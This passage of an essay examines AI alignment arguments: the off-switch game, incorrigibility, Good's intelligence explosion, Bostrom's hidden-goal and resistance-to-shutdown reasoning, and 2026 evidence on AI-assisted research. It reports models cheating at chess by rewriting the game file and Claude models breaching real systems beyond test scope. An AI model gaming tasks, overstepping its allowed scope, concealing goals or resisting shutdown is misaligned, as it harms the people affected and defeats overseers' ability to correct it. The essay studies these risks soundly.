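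Russell was partly criticising his own textbook. Russell and Norvig's chapter *Philosophical Foundations*, from an edition of the early 2000s, describes AI as "the quest for the best agent program" that a given computer can run. A computer with k bits of storage can hold 2ᵏ programs, so in theory one could test them all and keep the best, but this requires already having a way to score them.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes a "standard model" in which people build an optimising machine, give it a fixed objective and leave it to work. A later edition of the textbook finds the same pattern in control theory, operations research, statistics and economics, and Bellman's mathematics is a clear example. Russell objects that people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly, and that a more capable machine will do more damage with a wrong one. He suggests that this has already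 happened on social media. A program rewarded for clicks can show people what they like, but it can also gradually change them until their choices are easier to predict. The mechanism is plausible, but its effects are difficult to separate from everything else that changes people's opinions.

Russell proposes three principles in place of the standard model. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. He and his colleagues express the principles as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine receive the same reward but only the person knows the formula for it. The machine has to learn the formula from what the person does.

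Bellman would have recognised the method, since his own account of learning relies on estimates that improve with evidence. In an assistance game, the machine also has to estimate the criterion function.

### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about the goal also changes how a machine should treat its off switch. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to keep people away from the switch, since it will usually score less if it stops. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, studies a machine that is uncertain about its objective. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide whether to allow it.

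Suppose the machine thinks an action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Switching itself off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth, on average,

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

If the machine defers to a person who never makes a mistake, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is therefore worth 4 more than acting. The machine leaves the switch alone because the person's decision carries information about what the machine is maximising, and it needs no separate rule about obedience.

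Real people make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

At e = 0.1 this is 5, still well above the value of acting, but at e = 0.4 it is 2, which is no better than acting. If the person errs more often than that, the machine does better by ignoring them.

The same calculation works for any probability p that the action is good. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e, so deferring is better by 10(1 − p − e). Deferring therefore beats acting only while the person is less likely to be wrong than the machine is. A machine that is 95% sure the action is good would defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time. Safety in this game depends on the machine's uncertainty, which shrinks as the machine learns.

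Defenders of the approach can answer that a machine that is rightly 95% sure serves the person better by acting. Smitha Milli and colleagues, again including Russell, similarly argued in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017) that when people give imperfect orders, a machine that works out their preferences can do better for them than one that follows every order.

Both arguments depend on the machine's probabilities being sound. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey constructed cases in which programmers wrongly specify the set of reward functions the machine considers, and the machine loses its reason to obey a shutdown command. The usual remedy, which helps, is to start the machine with very broad uncertainty so that it rules out nothing people might want. But someone still has to write down the range of possibilities and the rule for learning from behaviour. A mistake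 in either resembles the higher-level error that Bellman described in organisms, because it affects everything the machine later infers.

Bellman's two complaints about criterion functions also raise problems for Russell's assistance games, which assume that a person has preferences the machine can discover. If no criterion function exists, because someone has never formed a preference or holds contradictory ones, more observation will not find one. If there are too many, because a machine's actions affect millions of people who want different things, the designer has to decide how to combine them. Russell discusses both problems at length. He accepts that people can be uncertain about their own preferences and can change them. For conflicts between people, he favours giving everyone's preferences equal weight, which is a moral choice that does not follow from the mathematics of uncertainty.

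### What recent models have done with their goals

Developers train leading language models on human writing and then reward behaviour that people or other programs rate highly. As far as is publicly known, they do not build these models as assistance games. Users give the models tasks in ordinary language, so the goal of each task is stated in words rather than as a formula.

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, told models to win at chess against a very strong program and gave them access to the computer running the game. In some games, models that reason through a problem before answering, such as OpenAI's o1-preview, tried to cheat without being prompted to, for instance by rewriting the file that recorded the position of the pieces. Older kinds of model tended to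 try this only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

The researchers asked for a win but did not ask for fair play. Wiener had this kind of situation in mind, where a request leaves out a condition that any human player would take for granted. His own game-playing machines were safer in one respect, because their programs allowed only legal moves.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had instructions to attack targets in what the testers told them was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. An earlier Anthropic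 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), blamed weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions "in pursuit of a narrow task".

The second of those faults is close to Wiener's warning, but the cases are an imperfect test of it because the testers had given the models false information about the world as well as a narrow goal, and had switched off the safeguards used in released models. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, although it has given METR, an outside evaluation group, wide access for an independent investigation.

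In a separate case at the UK's AI Security Institute, the testers had enabled internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection cannot explain what happened. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), they asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. It stayed within scope in the other 34. Because the same task did not always lead to the same behaviour, the fault is harder to repair than the one in the plant example, which the owner could correct by subtracting 5.

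Wiener's point about late correction also applies to the first group of incidents. One of the four happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August, after a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no other case as serious. No one had looked at the right records, so the delay did not require the models to outwit anyone.

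## Warnings drawn from reasoning about machines more capable than people

The bottle factory in Wiener's example could ruin its owner without being more intelligent than its owner. I. J. Good asked what would happen if someone built a machine more intelligent than any person. He first gave his answer in talks in October 1962 and January 1963 and had a full draft by April 1963, shortly before Bellman wrote about the explosion of automation.

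### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

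Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is stricter than his argument requires. A machine that was better than people at designing machines would start the same process even if it was hopeless at poetry. His argument also doesn't justify the word "unquestionably" in his prediction of an intelligence explosion. He showed that the next machine would be better, but not how much better, and a long series of ever smaller improvements would not be an explosion.

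Good also had to show that somebody could build the first machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He gave no calculation to support this.

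Good expected the machine to contain a vast artificial neural network of simple units working in parallel. People would teach it much as they teach a child, by positive and negative reinforcement. It would need to be fluent in ordinary language to learn quickly from its instructor and later to teach the instructor. This description fits today's language models fairly well. His prediction of the date was less accurate, since he thought it more likely than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

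Good opened his paper with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at no less than £100,000 million to the world, and Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might make humanity redundant instead of giving it a good chance of surviving indefinitely.

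Good's condition that the machine be docile is close to circular. People would already need enough control over the machine to get an honest answer about how to control it, and he did not explain how they would gain that control.

Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, quotes Good's 1962 essay on the social implications of artificial intelligence. Good expected intelligent machines to offer useful political and economic advice, made necessary by "the problems created by their own existence". One of these problems would be unemployment caused by simple robots that the machines had designed.

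Barrat also reports that Good changed his mind. In 1998 Good wrote a short biography of himself, in the third person, for an award from the IEEE Computer Society. His former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave Barrat a copy. In it Good recalled his opening sentence about the survival of man and wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

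This report comes only from Barrat, who argues in his book that the danger is real, but he quotes the document directly and explains how he got it. Good wrote that he suspected extinction, which does not quite show that he came to expect it. His view also changed less than Barrat suggests, since Good had already named human redundancy as a possibility in 1965. In 1998 he added a reason to think that people would go ahead anyway.

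### Bostrom's case

Nick Bostrom quotes Good's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) and tries to fill in what it leaves out, starting with the speed of improvement:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort grows slowly while people do the work, but once the system does most of the work itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If each doubling of intelligence also doubles recalcitrance, progress continues at a steady pace. Good's explosion therefore depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence grows, which no one can settle by definition.

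Bostrom next asks what goals such a system would have. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to an end, which does not determine the end. Dynamic programming illustrates this, because it finds the best policy for whatever criterion function someone supplies, whether that function counts lives saved or paperclips made. The thesis concerns only which combinations are possible, so it does not show that a machine built by people and taught from human writing is likely to have a bizarre goal.

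The thesis of instrumental convergence explains why even a mundane goal could be dangerous. A system whose goal is to make paperclips or prove theorems will achieve more if it keeps running, keeps its present goal, becomes more capable and acquires more resources. It could therefore resist being switched off, or use materials that people depend on, without any hostility towards them. Stuart Russell makes the same point in *Human Compatible* with a robot that has to fetch coffee and cannot do so if it is switched off. He designed his assistance games partly to remove the incentive to resist being switched off.

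Bostrom then considers whether one system could gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could stop it. This depends on how fast the system improves. If a project goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few days, a rival six months behind has no time to catch up. If the same change takes decades, rivals can copy the leader's methods, governments can step in, and several systems will probably coexist.

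He thinks a first failure could be final because a system with the wrong goal may hide it. If the system understands that people will correct or shut down a disobedient machine, it has a reason to behave well while it is weak. Its good behaviour in tests would then be very weak evidence that its goal is right. Once it is strong enough to resist, it would prevent its makers from changing its goal, so they could not learn from the failure and try again, as engineers usually do after an accident.

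The conclusion holds only if the system has a harmful goal, hides it successfully, and gains a decisive lead. If each condition has an even chance of being true and the three are independent, the probability of all three is one in eight, which is far from certain but a very large risk for something irreversible.

Bostrom and Russell have recently differed in emphasis on when superintelligence should be developed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now, who will die of age and disease if nothing changes. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that under many assumptions these people should accept a considerable chance of catastrophe. He often favours moving quickly until the technology works, then pausing briefly before full deployment. This brings him nearer to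 the hope in Good's opening sentence, although the result depends on leaving out future generations. Russell signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

### Two explosions

Good and Bellman both used the word "explosion", but for different processes. In Good's, each machine helps design the next one. In Bellman's, the pressure comes from consultants, firms and foreign competitors, and computers improve because engineers build better ones. Bellman's explosion would stop if people stopped pushing, whereas Good's would need little human help once it had begun.

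In his 1962 essay, Good shared Bellman's worry about unemployment but saw it as a side effect that the machines might help to cure. Bellman treated it as the main danger. In his 1958 letter, his February 1964 RAND paper and his Berkeley paper on consciousness, Bellman never warned that machines might escape human control.

One possible explanation is that Bellman distrusted bold forecasts. His letter about Simon and Newell supports this, but his RAND paper counts against it. There he wrote that anyone in computing could tell stories about embarrassing predictions from ten years earlier that had underestimated the need for computers. He also called the situation "without parallel in the history of the world", which is not cautious language. Besides, Good's warning is conditional, so someone can ask what an ultraintelligent machine would do without predicting when it will arrive.

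Bellman's view of what computers could do is a better explanation. The RAND memorandum that is probably his and the later Berkeley paper both describe existing computers as falling far short of the brain. Someone who held that view had little reason to spend time on machines that surpass everyone. This explains why Bellman might have found the question remote, but it doesn't imply that he would have rejected Good's answer, because he put no permanent limit on what computers could do.

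He may also have discussed the danger elsewhere, in the 1978 book or in one of his several hundred papers, but a gap in the record is not evidence either way. His low estimate of existing computers best fits the documents up to the early 1970s, though the question is open for 1978.

### Objections to the single runaway machine

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats Good's paragraph as the basic argument for an intelligence explosion and tries to state exactly what it must assume. He asks whether a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it does, each generation of systems can improve on the last by a similar proportion.

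Whether repeated improvement leads to an explosion depends on how the gains change from one machine to the next. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on a scale of ability and designs a second that scores 110. If each later gain is half the one before, the scores run 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, and never pass 120. If each gain is one and a half times the one before, the scores run 110, 125, 147.5 and so on, and the tenth improvement takes the score above 1,200. Both series fit Good's statement that each machine designs a better one, but only the second is an explosion. Choosing between them requires evidence about how difficult it becomes to design each better machine.

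A different objection is that there may never be one machine to worry about. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, argue that very capable AI may arrive as societies of agents that can together do more than any single model. They point out that major transitions in the history of life, from multicellular organisms to human culture, were social, and they expect the next intelligence explosion to be social too.

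If they are right, one system is less likely to gain the decisive lead Bostrom describes, because power would be spread over many agents and the people working with them. But they still expect an intelligence explosion, and a society of agents could also pursue a badly chosen goal. It would also be harder to know whom to hold responsible, which was Weizenbaum's worry about programs that large teams had patched together.

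Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to this whole line of reasoning in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but other people must turn it into useful products, and organisations must change how they work before they benefit. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little for decades, until they rearranged their buildings and production lines. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill people, Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution and regulation to slow adoption further.

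They also distinguish intelligence from power. A clever system can do only what its access to money, equipment and networks allows, so people can reduce the danger by limiting that access, monitoring the system and building in ways to stop it. They think a system that took instructions as literally as the paperclip maker would fail at small tasks long before anybody trusted it with large ones. They want governments to focus on making society resilient, and warn that restricting AI to a few trusted companies would itself concentrate power.

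Bostrom's argument about hidden goals is the obvious reply to the point about small tasks. A system that lacks ability will fail early, but one that understands what its makers want to see can pass every small test. Limiting access is a stronger proposal, and security engineers use it everywhere, but it depends on people setting the limits correctly. They failed to do so in the four cases where Claude models broke into real systems from a misconfigured test. Those cases weaken any assurance that ordinary controls will work, though the models were not seeking power and did not gain lasting control of anything.

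Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to Bellman than to Good. They explain the effects of machines by looking at firms, professions and the rules they work under, as he did, and they think society can manage the change if it prepares. But they think institutions slow automation down, whereas Bellman thought institutions would speed it up. Employment changed far more gradually in the decades after 1964 than he feared, which fits their view better.

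But Good's argument depends more on how quickly the AI industry adopts its own tools than on how quickly the economy as a whole does. An intelligence explosion would start inside the laboratories that build AI, where the engineers already understand the tools and need no outsider's permission to use them on their own work. Those laboratories could keep using AI to build better AI even if hospitals took thirty years to adopt the results.

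### Signs of the loop in 2026

The laboratories have adopted AI very quickly. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the share of the company's code changes in which AI did about three-quarters of the work rose from nearly 44% in April 2026 to 91% in September. Around 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

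The effect on the pace of research is harder to see. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

The following month, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its growing capabilities. He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself.

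The two statements are in tension, but they can both be true. Suppose that writing code takes half the time of a research project and that AI makes it eight times as fast. The rest takes as long as before, so the project needs

0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8 = 0.5625

of its original time and runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time at all, the project would only run twice as fast. If coding takes a fifth of the time, the limit is 1.25. AI can therefore be a major help in building its successors while people's decisions, or the wait for experiments to finish, hold back the whole.

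The company also had reason to find no acceleration in a safety report, where that would reassure readers, and to report acceleration in an interview about new products. The October finding deserves more weight because it came from a formal assessment of the whole research process, although the company was assessing itself.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. The amount of code does not measure discoveries, and Anthropic does not treat it as if it did. The company writes that AI is speeding up its work, but that systems able to design and develop their successors without people do not exist yet and are not inevitable.

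As machines take over the coding, progress depends more on the choice of experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose them. They gave each model eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent carried them out, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

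They scored the models by how efficiently they used computing. A model that reaches an expert's result with half the experimental computing has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the twenty models tested, with a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed about 43% of the computing the experts used. It also cost roughly a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. The multiplier estimate is imprecise because there were only eight tasks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be slight or very large.

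The trend is the most striking result and also the least secure. The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. Jaffe and Sherburn found no change of pace when they measured the quality of the final results instead, with a doubling every 14.6 months throughout, so the recent acceleration may not be the start of an explosion. Models seem to be reaching a given result much sooner, but not improving on it by more than the older trend would predict. That speed is valuable to a laboratory because computing is expensive, but it is weaker evidence for Good's premise than a break in both measures would be.

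*TasteVal* also gives the model its problem, whereas a machine that designs its successors would have to find its own. The evidence on choosing problems is less favourable to machines. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Choices of question are hard to score because experts disagree about them. Anthropic built a test from experienced researchers' preferences between 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimated that human researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time.

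*IdeaTaste* (2026) covers far more proposals, over 90,000, in four areas of computer science, including automated research. It compares what AI agents propose with the papers that people in the same field went on to publish in 2026. The agents fell well short. They could find the directions a field was taking but were worse at turning them into the particular approaches that researchers pursued. This is good evidence that the agents do not yet choose research as people do. However, a low score would be weak evidence that a machine was not ultraintelligent, because such a machine's best ideas might resemble nothing that people were about to publish.
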